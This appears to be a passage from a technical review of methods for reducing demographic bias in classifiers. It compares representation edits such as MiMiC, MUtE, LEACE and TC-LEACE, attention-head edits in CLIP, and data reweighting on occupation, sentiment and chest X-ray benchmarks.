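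In the earlier one-dimensional example, mean matching adds 3 to each number, while MiMiC halves it and then adds 3. Suppose a frozen classifier predicts "surgeon" for anything above 5. Mean matching moves a female surgeon from 3 to 6, so she is classified correctly, but MiMiC moves her only to 4.5, which is below the cut-off. Retraining the classifier could lower the cut-off, but freezing it keeps the cut-off at 5.

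Freezing and the type of classifier may both have contributed to MiMiC's poor result. Singh and colleagues used logistic regression, while Simai and colleagues used a neural network with five hidden layers. Retraining that network on MiMiC's vectors would separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

The edits that narrowed the gaps also made the classifier less accurate for women. The men's vectors and the classifier did not change, so the men's predictions stayed the same and any loss of accuracy must come from the predictions for women. If the accuracies in the table cover both genders, the women's accuracy on BERT fell by about 5 percentage points with mean matching and 14 with MiMiC. An edit can raise the recognition rate for female surgeons and still lower accuracy for women overall.

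### What a frozen test can miss

The frozen gender classifier labelled more than 99% of the converted vectors as male after each of the three edits. But a new classifier may still detect that these vectors came from women.

Simai and colleagues tested this on biographies with another language model, Llama-2-7B. New probes identified the original gender with 78.1% accuracy from unedited vectors, 93.8% after mean matching, and 89.1% after MiMiC. Only the autoencoder lowered the accuracy, to 63.3%. An edit can therefore cause an old classifier to misclassify gender while making the original gender easier for a new one to detect.

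The paper also includes a test with a frozen classifier that reports the gap for unedited vectors, but it concerns toxic language instead of gender. Simai and colleagues took vectors for toxic prompts from the language model Qwen2.5-7B and moved them towards the vectors for non-toxic prompts. A frozen classifier then sorted the prompts into 20 topics defined by a clustering program.

| Edit | Topic accuracy | RMS TPR gap |
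|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 0.195 |
| Mean matching | 47.9% | 0.121 |
| MiMiC | 41.7% | 0.160 |
| Autoencoder | 44.8% | 0.080 |

MiMiC does narrow the gap here, but mean matching again narrows it more and preserves more accuracy. The autoencoder has a clearer advantage over mean matching than it did on the biographies, but it loses 3 points of accuracy. Its advantage with a frozen classifier may therefore depend on the attribute.

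### Gender information in CLIP's attention heads

Another way to work with a frozen classifier is to find the parts of the encoder that supply the gender information. Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, tried this with CLIP, a model that turns images and text into vectors in the same space. In their test, CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing the image's vector with those for descriptions of 42 occupations.

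The encoder has 384 attention heads, small units that combine information from different parts of the image. Each head adds a contribution to the final vector, so researchers can study and edit the contributions separately. Yasser and colleagues averaged each head's contribution over the photographs for each occupation and checked how closely each average matched the vectors for gender terms, such as "woman" or "masculine face", and for the occupation itself.

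They identified four heads this way, all in the last three layers. For every photograph, they replaced these heads' contributions with their average over all the photographs. The classifier stayed frozen, and the edit didn't require knowing the gender of the person in a new photograph. The table shows the effect on photographs of doctors.

| Prediction for true doctors | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
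| Women labelled "doctor" | 13.4% | 29.6% |
| Men labelled "doctor" | 37.2% | 38.3% |
| Women labelled "nurse" | 78.2% | 55.3% |
| Men labelled "nurse" | 39.4% | 36.7% |

The gap in true positive rate (TPR) between male and female doctors fell from 23.8 to 8.7 percentage points, almost entirely because the classifier recognised more of the women. Most of the improvement came from a single head in the final layer, and editing that head alone raised the TPR for women to 26.3%.

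The overall effect was much smaller. Yasser and colleagues measured it with Cramér's V, which is 0 if women and men in the same occupation receive the same mix of predictions, and 1 if their gender can be determined from the prediction alone. The average fell from 0.381 to 0.362. Accuracy over all 42 occupations rose from 64.3% to 64.7%, but accuracy for nurses fell by 5.4 points. The classifier had been recognising some nurses partly because they were women, so weakening the link between women and nursing made it better at recognising doctors but worse at recognising nurses.

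The researchers present the edit as a way to diagnose bias, not as a remedy. They chose the thresholds for selecting heads by trying 2,400 combinations on the same photographs they used for the results, and they accepted only combinations that didn't lower accuracy. The small rise in accuracy is therefore weak evidence. The fall in Cramér's V is more convincing, because editing four random heads from the same layers left it at 0.381 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.002.

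The approach didn't work for age. Editing three heads that seemed to carry age information lowered Cramér's V only from 0.224 to 0.222. The classifier still recognised 44.8% of older guards, compared with about 90% of young ones.

### Counterfactual vectors as training data

To test counterfactual training data, Saillenfest trained a neural network to classify occupations using 50,000 original vectors and one counterfactual for each. The classifier then predicted occupations from unedited vectors. Saillenfest compared MUtE with mean matching (called "mean difference" in the study) and MiMiC (called "linear optimal transport").

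The MUtE test had two versions. In the first, every training text had both a gender label and an occupation label. In the second, one set of texts had gender labels and another had occupation labels. Saillenfest fitted MUtE to the gender-labelled set and used it to create counterfactuals for the occupation-labelled set, using a classifier to predict the missing gender labels.

| Counterfactuals from | Accuracy | RMS TPR gap | Demographic parity difference |
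|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 0.171 | 0.568 |
| Mean matching | 73.9% | 0.136 | 0.534 |
| MiMiC | 73.3% | 0.099 | 0.449 |
| MUtE, both labels | 75.6% | 0.099 | 0.464 |
| MUtE, separate labels | 76.1% | 0.105 | 0.470 |

MiMiC does well again, cutting the gap by 42%, compared with 20% for mean matching. This classifier is also a neural network, so nonlinearity alone doesn't explain why MiMiC failed in the frozen test. It more likely failed because a classifier has to be trained on MiMiC's vectors to benefit from them.

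This test also compares MiMiC and MUtE on the same biographies with the same type of classifier, which the benchmarks for retrained classifiers did not do. The two methods produce the same gap when MUtE has both labels, but MUtE's accuracy is 2.3 points higher. That difference is well outside the reported margins of error, so MUtE, the nonlinear method, has a real but modest advantage. MiMiC has a slightly smaller demographic parity difference.

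The version with separate labels does almost as well. An organisation that has occupation labels but no gender labels for its biographies could therefore fit MUtE to someone else's gender-labelled biographies, provided that they resemble its own and the same encoder produces both sets of vectors.

All of these methods lower accuracy by at least 2 points. One likely reason is that some counterfactuals resemble a different occupation but keep their original label.

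Even so, random "professor" answers could match the gap of 0.099 only at an accuracy of about 58%, compared with 73.3% for MiMiC and 75.6% for MUtE.

On the DIAL tweets, where the classifier predicts sentiment, the nonlinear method, MUtE, has a larger advantage than on the biographies. The RMS gap was 0.155 without counterfactuals, 0.154 with mean matching and 0.144 with MiMiC. With MUtE it was 0.114 or 0.109, depending on the version. Accuracy stayed within half a point of the original 75.8% in every case. MiMiC, which matches means and covariances, therefore reduced the gap only slightly on the tweets, although its gap on the biographies was about the same as MUtE's.

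### Turning edited vectors back into text

An edited vector is hard to inspect directly. Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals*, convert such vectors back into biographies. Two of the four researchers later worked on MANCE. Their method has four steps:

1. An encoder turns a biography into a vector.
2. An edit, such as LEACE or MiMiC, changes the vector.
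3. A language model trained to reverse the encoder writes a first draft from the edited vector.
4. A second model encodes the draft, compares the result with the edited vector and revises the text. It does this 20 times.

The researchers also tested MiMiC+, which applies MiMiC and then pushes the vector further towards the target gender. (The formula in the paper has this push pointing back towards the original gender, but the results show the opposite.)

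The edits usually changed the gender that annotators perceived. After MiMiC converted women's biographies to male ones, annotators judged 82% of the subjects to be men, compared with 3% before. When it converted men's biographies to female ones, the share judged to be women rose from 10% to 86%.

LEACE is supposed to remove gender, not reverse it. After this edit, annotators judged 66% of the originally female subjects and 64% of the originally male ones to be men. The two groups had become hard to tell apart, as intended, but the texts were rarely neutral. The model that generates the text often has to use a pronoun, and it usually produced a male one.

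To find out what else had changed, Avitan and colleagues compared the texts with biographies that had gone through the same process without an edit. Changing biographies from male to female made "maternal" and "domestic" more common, while the reverse edit made "developer" and "managers" more common. In doctors' biographies, the edit from male to female often replaced "Dr." with "Ms".

The edits sometimes changed a person's occupation along with their gender. In one example, MiMiC turned a male paediatrician certified by the American Board of Pediatrics into a woman certified by "the American Academy of Nurse Practitioners in Pediatrics". In another, MiMiC+ turned a man with an MD into a woman with the credentials of a registered nurse.

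Changes to individual words are weaker evidence, because the lists of words that changed most include meaningless strings such as "kau" and "1215242727", and the conversion also alters places and numbers for no clear reason. However, the changes in job titles and qualifications fit the known differences between the women's and men's occupations in the dataset.

The researchers then added the generated biographies to the original training texts and trained occupation classifiers based on the language model RoBERTa. The gaps below are in percentage points.

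| Training texts | Accuracy | RMS TPR gap |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 86.4% | 14.3 |
| Originals without gender markers | 85.3% | 11.2 |
| Originals + LEACE texts | 86.6% | 13.0 |
| Originals + MiMiC texts | 86.1% | 12.1 |
| Originals + MiMiC+ texts | 85.8% | 10.6 |

Only the MiMiC+ texts reduce bias more than deleting pronouns and other overt gender markers does, although Avitan and colleagues conclude this about the added texts in general. Deleting the markers is much simpler than adding the LEACE or MiMiC texts and narrows the gap more, but it lowers accuracy slightly more.

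MiMiC reduced the gap by 15% here, compared with 42% when Saillenfest added edited vectors directly, but accuracy also fell much less. The studies used different classifiers and amounts of data, so the decoding step may not explain the difference. The accuracies may also be too high, because the training and evaluation data may overlap. The paper gives the same male and female biography counts for the training set as for a subset of the data used for evaluation.

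Saillenfest used the same kind of decoder to compare MUtE with the linear edits on 628 short biographies. The table shows how often gendered words in the decoded text, such as "she" or "his", matched the intended gender. It also gives BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the wording matches a correct counterfactual made by swapping gendered words. The first row shows how much the decoder itself changes the text, because it uses the vectors of those counterfactuals.

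| Source of the vector | Gendered words that match | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Correct counterfactual text | 98% | 78.7 |
| Mean matching | 46% | 61.0 |
| MiMiC | 65% | 60.5 |
| MUtE | 85% | 32.9 |
| Linear imitation of MUtE | 92% | 31.2 |

The linear edits often leave a text half changed. In one example, MiMiC turned "He received his BA" into "He received her BA", while MUtE changed both pronouns. Saillenfest argues that the linear methods get high BLEU scores largely because they change too little.

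That can't fully explain MUtE's low score, because the vectors of the correct counterfactuals produce the right gendered words and still score 78.7. MUtE must also be changing other details. In the same biography, it changed a college's location from Pennsylvania to South Carolina and invented an "Eric University".

The last row of the table comes from two linear maps, one for each direction, that Saillenfest fitted to reproduce MUtE's counterfactuals. These maps changed the gendered words more often than MUtE, with a similar loss of detail. MUtE's advantage over MiMiC at changing these words therefore doesn't require a nonlinear edit, although Saillenfest needed MUtE to find the maps.

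## Studies of whether hiding the attribute makes predictions fairer

The link between gender and occupation is the same in every test on the biographies, so these benchmarks can't show how an edit's effect depends on that link. Some researchers therefore vary it. Others compare many methods to see whether the ones that hide the attribute best also leave the smallest gaps between groups. Much of this evidence comes from tasks with only two classes.

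### Varying the link between class and group

In the INLP study, Ravfogel and colleagues classified the DIAL tweets as happy or sad, so their test had two classes. They varied how often each sentiment occurred with each dialect. The TPR gap grew with the imbalance, and INLP reduced accuracy the most where the imbalance was greatest.

Singh and colleagues ran a similar two-class test of mean matching and MiMiC. In every version of their data, half the tweets were positive and half were in African-American English, but the share of African-American English tweets that were positive ranged from 50% to 95% across versions. The researchers moved Llama 2's vectors for Standard American English tweets towards those for African-American English tweets, and used logistic regression to predict sentiment. It is unclear from the paper whether they retrained the classifier after each edit. Each cell of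 the table gives accuracy, followed by the RMS TPR gap.

| African-American English tweets that are positive | No edit | Mean matching | MiMiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84.5%, 0.064 | 84.5%, 0.047 | 83.8%, 0.048 |
| 65% | 86.6%, 0.096 | 81.2%, 0.014 | 80.4%, 0.028 |
| 80% | 88.1%, 0.134 | 73.6%, 0.021 | 73.4%, 0.041 |
| 90% | 89.8%, 0.165 | 69.5%, 0.043 | 68.7%, 0.038 |
| 95% | 90.7%, 0.193 | 64.7%, 0.069 | 64.7%, 0.086 |

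Without an edit, the gap triples as the skew increases. Singh and colleagues write that both edits completely removed this dependence. Their figures support this claim up to 90% skew, since the remaining gaps show no clear trend, but at 95% the gap under each edit is larger than at any other level. MiMiC has no advantage over mean matching here, unlike in the biography benchmark.

The edits also reduce accuracy more as the skew increases, by up to 26 percentage points. These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text reports accuracy after editing as 75.1% on balanced data and 63.5% at 95% skew, and doesn't explain why its figures differ from those in the appendix.

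Much of this loss of accuracy is unavoidable if the test tweets have the same skew as the training tweets. They probably do, because the unedited classifier becomes more accurate as the skew increases, presumably by using dialect as a clue. At 95% skew, a classifier that predicted "positive" equally often for both dialects could be right at most 55% of the time. The edited classifiers are right 64.7% of the time, so they must still predict "positive" at least 19 percentage points more often for African-American English.

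The edits are much better than random answers at moderate skews but not at the highest one. At 80%, replacing randomly chosen predictions with "positive" could match mean matching's gap only at 56% accuracy, while mean matching is 73.6% accurate. At 95%, random answers would be 64.5% accurate at mean matching's gap and 68.1% accurate at MiMiC's, so mean matching is no better than random answers and MiMiC is worse.

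Hiding the attribute may not lower accuracy when the test data don't share the training data's skew. Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, trained sentiment classifiers on tweets in which 80% of the African-American English examples were happy and 80% of the others were sad. The test tweets had no such link between dialect and sentiment. The standard classifier was 72.3% accurate, with a gap of 0.388. INLP cut the gap to 0.144 and raised accuracy to 73.3%. A classifier that relies on dialect makes more mistakes when dialect no longer predicts sentiment, so removing dialect information can improve accuracy.

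### SPLINCE on skewed data

Holstege and colleagues also removed the link from their test data when they compared SPLINCE with LEACE and SAL. Their occupation test had two classes, professors and everyone else. For each level of skew, they trained BERT on the task, edited its final vectors, and refitted a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights.

As the skew increased, SPLINCE outperformed the other edits in overall and worst-group accuracy. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among female professors, male professors, women in other occupations, and men in other occupations. With two classes, these four accuracies are the groups' true positive rates (TPRs), so raising the lowest one limits the size of any TPR gap. If the lowest is 80%, no gap can exceed 20 percentage points. The paper doesn't report the gaps.

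SPLINCE also did better in a two-class test on toxic comments, where the edit removed information about which language a comment was in (English, French or German). Without the penalty on the weights, fully trained classifiers would make the same predictions whichever of the three edits was used.

Holstege and colleagues then tested frozen language models, where the edits can differ without any penalty. The models completed sentences about people in various professions, and the researchers measured what made "he" more likely than "she" as the next word. Each profession had a stereotype score, which is high for "plumber", and a factual score, which is high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". They wanted to remove the influence of the stereotype and keep that of the facts.

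All three edits removed most of the stereotype's influence. Before the edits, raising the stereotype score by one unit multiplied the odds of "he" by between 3.6 and 4.0, depending on the model. Afterwards, it multiplied them by between 0.79 and 0.88, where 1 would mean no influence. The table gives the corresponding multipliers for the factual score.

| Model | No edit | SAL | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
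| Llama 2 7B | 15.7 | 5.9 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2 | 4.8 | 16.3 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.0 | 3.5 | 7.7 | 13.4 |

SPLINCE leaves the factual score with more influence than the other edits do on every model. It doesn't keep that influence constant, because it preserves only one property of the vectors, their covariance with a label. On the two Llama 2 models, the factual score had more influence after the edit than before.

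In another test, which was multiclass, frozen models predicted which of 40 professions a pronoun referred to. In some sentences, the pronoun contradicted the stereotype. SPLINCE raised accuracy more than LEACE and SAL did on two of the three models, mainly by raising it on those sentences.

An edit that removes useful information may remove mainly the useful information tied to the attribute, as the autoencoder did in the simulation by Simai and colleagues.

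### Leakage and gaps across eight methods

Shen and colleagues tested whether methods with less leakage have smaller TPR gaps, an assumption made in many earlier papers. They trained encoders to predict sentiment from the tweets and all 28 occupations from the biographies, and measured leakage with a neural probe on each encoder's final vectors.

Their comparison included standard training, INLP and adversarial training with three adversaries. It also included FairBatch and EO-GLB, which change how often training examples appear or how much they count, and Gate, which gives the classifier each person's gender as an extra input. Their own two methods, Con-DP and Con-EO, pull together the vectors of texts in the same class and push apart those of texts from the same group, so that the groups mix. Con-DP mixes the groups across the whole dataset, and Con-EO within each class. The table gives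 the results for the biographies.

| Method | Accuracy | RMS TPR gap | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 82.3% | 0.149 | 98.0% |
| INLP | 82.3% | 0.114 | 97.6% |
| Adversarial training | 81.9% | 0.094 | 88.6% |
| Gate | 83.7% | 0.096 | 100.0% |
| FairBatch | 82.2% | 0.105 | 98.0% |
| EO-GLB | 81.7% | 0.116 | 97.2% |
| Con-DP | 82.1% | 0.157 | 76.3% |
| Con-EO | 81.8% | 0.148 | 84.9% |

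Con-DP has the least leakage and the largest gap. Gate reveals everyone's gender, yet it has the highest accuracy and a gap almost as small as adversarial training's. Hiding gender is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a small gap. However, Gate requires each person's gender to make a prediction, and an employer may not be allowed to use that information.

Overall, the correlation between how well the attribute was hidden and how small the gaps were was 0.072 on the tweets and −0.222 on the biographies. The negative figure would mean that gaps were slightly larger when gender was better hidden. Shen and colleagues conclude that there is little or no linear relationship.

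These correlations are very uncertain. The researchers sorted the methods into five families, fitted a distribution to the results of five training runs per method, and drew 20,000 artificial samples for each family. These samples add no information, because the comparison still rests on eight methods. Gate also lowers the correlation, since it was not designed to hide gender.

The choice of probe also matters. INLP removes only information that a linear probe can use, and it cut the gap on the biographies by 23% while the neural probe's accuracy hardly changed. A linear probe might have tracked the gaps better, because the classifier applied to the final vectors is often also linear.

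None of the methods came close to hiding gender completely. Even with Con-DP, the probe was right 76.3% of the time, compared with about 54% for always guessing "man". The study therefore can't show what happens to the gaps when almost no gender information remains.

Con-DP's results also depend on the number of classes. On the two-class tweets, it had the least leakage of any method, 54.2%, and cut the gap from 0.388 to 0.119. Shen and colleagues suspected that having many classes makes it hard to separate occupations while mixing genders, so they built smaller versions of the biographies dataset. Their approach had one of the best balances between accuracy and fairness with two occupations, but the worst with eight.

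Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, cite this study as evidence that leakage and fairness are largely uncorrelated. Their own experiments concern association bias, or how a model encodes words that refer to a group, for example by placing "man" closer than "woman" to "doctor". Across widely used language models, they found no correlation between this bias and differences in performance between groups of users.

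They explain why with an invented population of northerners, southerners, easterners and westerners. Suppose only southerners use the word "northern", and they use it as an insult. A sentiment classifier will learn that "northern" is negative. Removing this association doesn't help northerners, who never use the word, but it makes the classifier worse at recognising negative texts by southerners. The example is less relevant to the biographies, where the text is about the person whose occupation the classifier predicts.

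### Leakage within each class

A single leakage score combines two ways of learning someone's gender, and only one of them depends on the vectors. He and colleagues separate the two in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*:

- *Imputation* uses only the class. If most nurses are women, anyone who knows that a person is a nurse can guess her gender without seeing her vector.
- *Conditional leakage* is what the vector reveals about gender among people in the same class, such as female and male nurses.

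Conditional leakage is more relevant to TPR gaps because both compare people in the same class. Without conditional leakage, no classifier that used only the vectors could have a TPR gap.

The paper measures leakage by a probe's AUROC. This is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random person with the attribute than to a random person without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. For two classes, the highest AUROC that imputation alone can reach is

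½ + ½ |π₁ − π₀|

where π₁ and π₀ are the shares of the two groups that belong to the class. If 80% of women and 20% of men are nurses, the limit is 0.8. A probe that beats it must be using conditional leakage. A probe that stays below it may be using conditional leakage as well, so a low score doesn't rule it out.

He and colleagues tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task had two classes, collapsed lung or not. The attribute to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. About 88% of the patients with a tube had a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others, so imputing the diagnosis from the tube alone could reach an AUROC of 0.886.

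The study compared LEACE with TC-LEACE, which equalises the group means within each class, on vectors of 768 numbers from RAD-DINO, an encoder for chest X-rays. The X-rays used to fit the edits, train the probes and test the results came from different patients. All figures in the table are AUROCs.

| | No edit | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
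| Detecting a tube, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Diagnosis, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Diagnosis, neural classifier | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

LEACE passed the usual checks. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the edit, and the strongest probe on new data stayed below the imputation limit. But among patients with the same diagnosis, a probe could still detect tubes with an AUROC of 0.771. LEACE would also look better than TC-LEACE on the overall score, although the two leave about the same conditional leakage.

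The main difference is in the linear diagnosis classifier, which loses 0.176 with LEACE but only 0.042 with TC-LEACE. About 73% of LEACE's loss comes from comparisons between patients with a tube and patients without one. LEACE makes the average score the same in both groups, largely by lowering the scores of patients with a tube, even though a collapsed lung is far more common among them.

The paper doesn't report TPR gaps directly, but its figures contain an average of them. For each group of patients with a collapsed lung, it gives the probability that the classifier scores a patient in the group above a random patient with neither a collapsed lung nor a tube. This probability is the group's TPR, averaged over cut-offs set at the comparison patients' scores.

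| Average TPR for collapsed lungs, linear classifier | No edit | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a tube | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
| Patients without a tube | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Gap | 0.063 | −0.194 | 0.033 |

LEACE tripled the gap and reversed its direction, while TC-LEACE roughly halved it. This is strong evidence that hiding an attribute linearly can make a retrained linear classifier less fair when class and group are closely linked. TC-LEACE needs class labels as well as attribute labels to fit the edit, but not to apply it.

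A larger set of two-class tests used celebrity photographs and 85 pairs of features, such as smiling and high cheekbones. Each test used vectors from four encoders. After LEACE, probes given the true class still detected the hidden feature with an AUROC of 0.860 to 0.900, depending on the encoder. Between 91% and 97% of the original conditional leakage remained.

In most of these pairs, the two features were only weakly linked, and TC-LEACE had little advantage. In the third of pairs with the strongest links, it removed about two-thirds of the linear classifier's loss from comparisons between groups. Across all 85 pairs, the improvement wasn't statistically significant after He and colleagues corrected for multiple tests.

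They also tried SPLINCE on the X-rays, where its results for retrained linear classifiers and probes differed from LEACE's by at most 0.009. SPLINCE's advantage on the skewed biographies therefore may not appear in other retrained classifiers.

Shifting each group by a constant made the attribute easier to detect, raising a neural probe's AUROC within each diagnosis by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with unedited vectors. This edit subtracts the difference between the group means, so it moves the groups relative to each other exactly as mean matching does. Simai and colleagues found the same problem on biographies, where mean matching made the original gender easier for a new probe to detect.

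He and colleagues recommend measuring leakage within each class, and also erasing the attribute within each class when the two are strongly linked. But neither LEACE nor TC-LEACE prevented nonlinear probes from recovering the attribute. TC-LEACE also needs enough examples of every combination of class and group. Only about 100 of the X-rays used to fit it showed a tube without a collapsed lung, which made that direction hard to estimate. The same problem would arise for several of the 28 occupations, such as rappers, few of whom are women.

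### Changing the training data instead

An alternative to editing vectors is to rebalance the classifier's training data. *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2024) tested several ways of doing this with all 28 occupations.

The simplest methods change how much each biography counts. Oversampling repeats biographies from under-represented groups, and undersampling drops some from over-represented ones. Reweighting keeps every biography but multiplies its effect on training by

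P(occupation) × P(gender) / P(occupation and gender)

If women are 46.3% of all people in the data and 14.6% of the surgeons, each female surgeon gets a weight of 3.2 and each male surgeon a weight of 0.63. Gender and occupation are unrelated in the weighted data. Counterfactual augmentation instead adds a copy of each biography with words such as "he" and "she" swapped.

Chen and colleagues measured two kinds of TPR gap. The statistical gap is the usual difference between women and men. The causal gap compares each biography with its gender-swapped copy, so it measures only the effect of the swapped words. The table gives the RMS of each gap in percentage points for a fine-tuned BERT.

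| Training data | Accuracy | Statistical gap | Causal gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.6% | 7.5 | 1.46 |
| Oversampled | 95.7% | 6.2 | 0.81 |
| Undersampled | 95.0% | 5.3 | 0.60 |
| Reweighted | 95.5% | 4.6 | 0.38 |
| Counterfactual copies | 95.7% | 6.5 | 0.14 |
| Reweighted, with counterfactual copies | 95.8% | 4.6 | 0.15 |

Reweighting cut the statistical gap by 38% and had almost no effect on accuracy. Counterfactual copies nearly eliminated the causal gap but cut the statistical gap by only 13%, which is within the variation between training runs. Combining the two methods made both gaps small. The pattern was the same in ALBERT, another language model, where reweighting cut the statistical gap by 46% and counterfactual copies cut it by 7%.

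The copies reduce the statistical gap so little because they change only a short list of words. Chen and colleagues illustrated this by setting a bag-of-words classifier's weights for those words to zero. The causal gap disappeared for every occupation, but most occupations still had a statistical gap because other words in the biographies also correlate with gender. A small causal gap therefore doesn't mean that a classifier identifies women's and men's occupations equally well.

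In a two-class test on toxic comments, reweighting the data for BERT improved one measure but worsened the other. It halved the difference between how often the model labelled comments about women and comments about men as toxic, but increased the effect of swapping the gendered words from 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points.

Reweighting compares well with editing representations. Its 38% reduction is close to MiMiC's 40% in the benchmark with retrained classifiers and BERT vectors, where MiMiC lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. The comparison is only rough, because Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the whole language model and kept each biography's first sentence, replacing the job title with a blank. This made the occupations much easier to recognise, which limited how large the gaps could be. A fair test would apply both methods to the same texts and classifier.

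### The case for reusable representations

Reweighting fixes one classifier at a time, so predicting something else means starting again with group labels and new class labels for the training data. Erasure methods such as LEACE need no class labels, and one set of edited vectors can serve many tasks. Lechner and colleagues quote an earlier paper that praises such representations as "composable and not ad hoc", because using them would supposedly be enough to make any classifier fair.

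Lechner and colleagues proved that no useful representation can guarantee fair predictions for every task and population. A weaker argument for hiding the attribute is that it restricts every classifier trained on the same vectors, whereas a small gap between groups in one classifier doesn't show that the next will have a small gap too. This argument holds for demographic parity. If the two groups are equally large and the best possible probe identifies the group with only 55% accuracy, the total variation distance between the groups' distributions of predicted classes can't exceed 10% for any classifier, regardless of the number of classes.

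The limit is useful only when very little leakage remains. At a probe accuracy of 76%, about the lowest that Shen and colleagues achieved on the biographies, the same calculation allows a distance of up to 52%, more than most classifiers would have without any edit. This may partly explain why they found so little correlation. Elazar and Goldberg, who argued that fully hiding an attribute makes a classifier fair, also warned that eliminating leakage is "far from trivial". A probe may also miss information that a better one would find, which would make the true limit higher than the calculated one.

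Even perfect erasure sets no such limit on TPR gaps. If an organisation publishes edited vectors, each user would therefore still need to measure the gaps in their own classifier. The argument for erasure is stronger when the attribute is private, as with the chest tubes, because leakage is then the harm to prevent. Even then, the vectors shouldn't reveal more about the attribute than the class already does, and checking this requires class labels.
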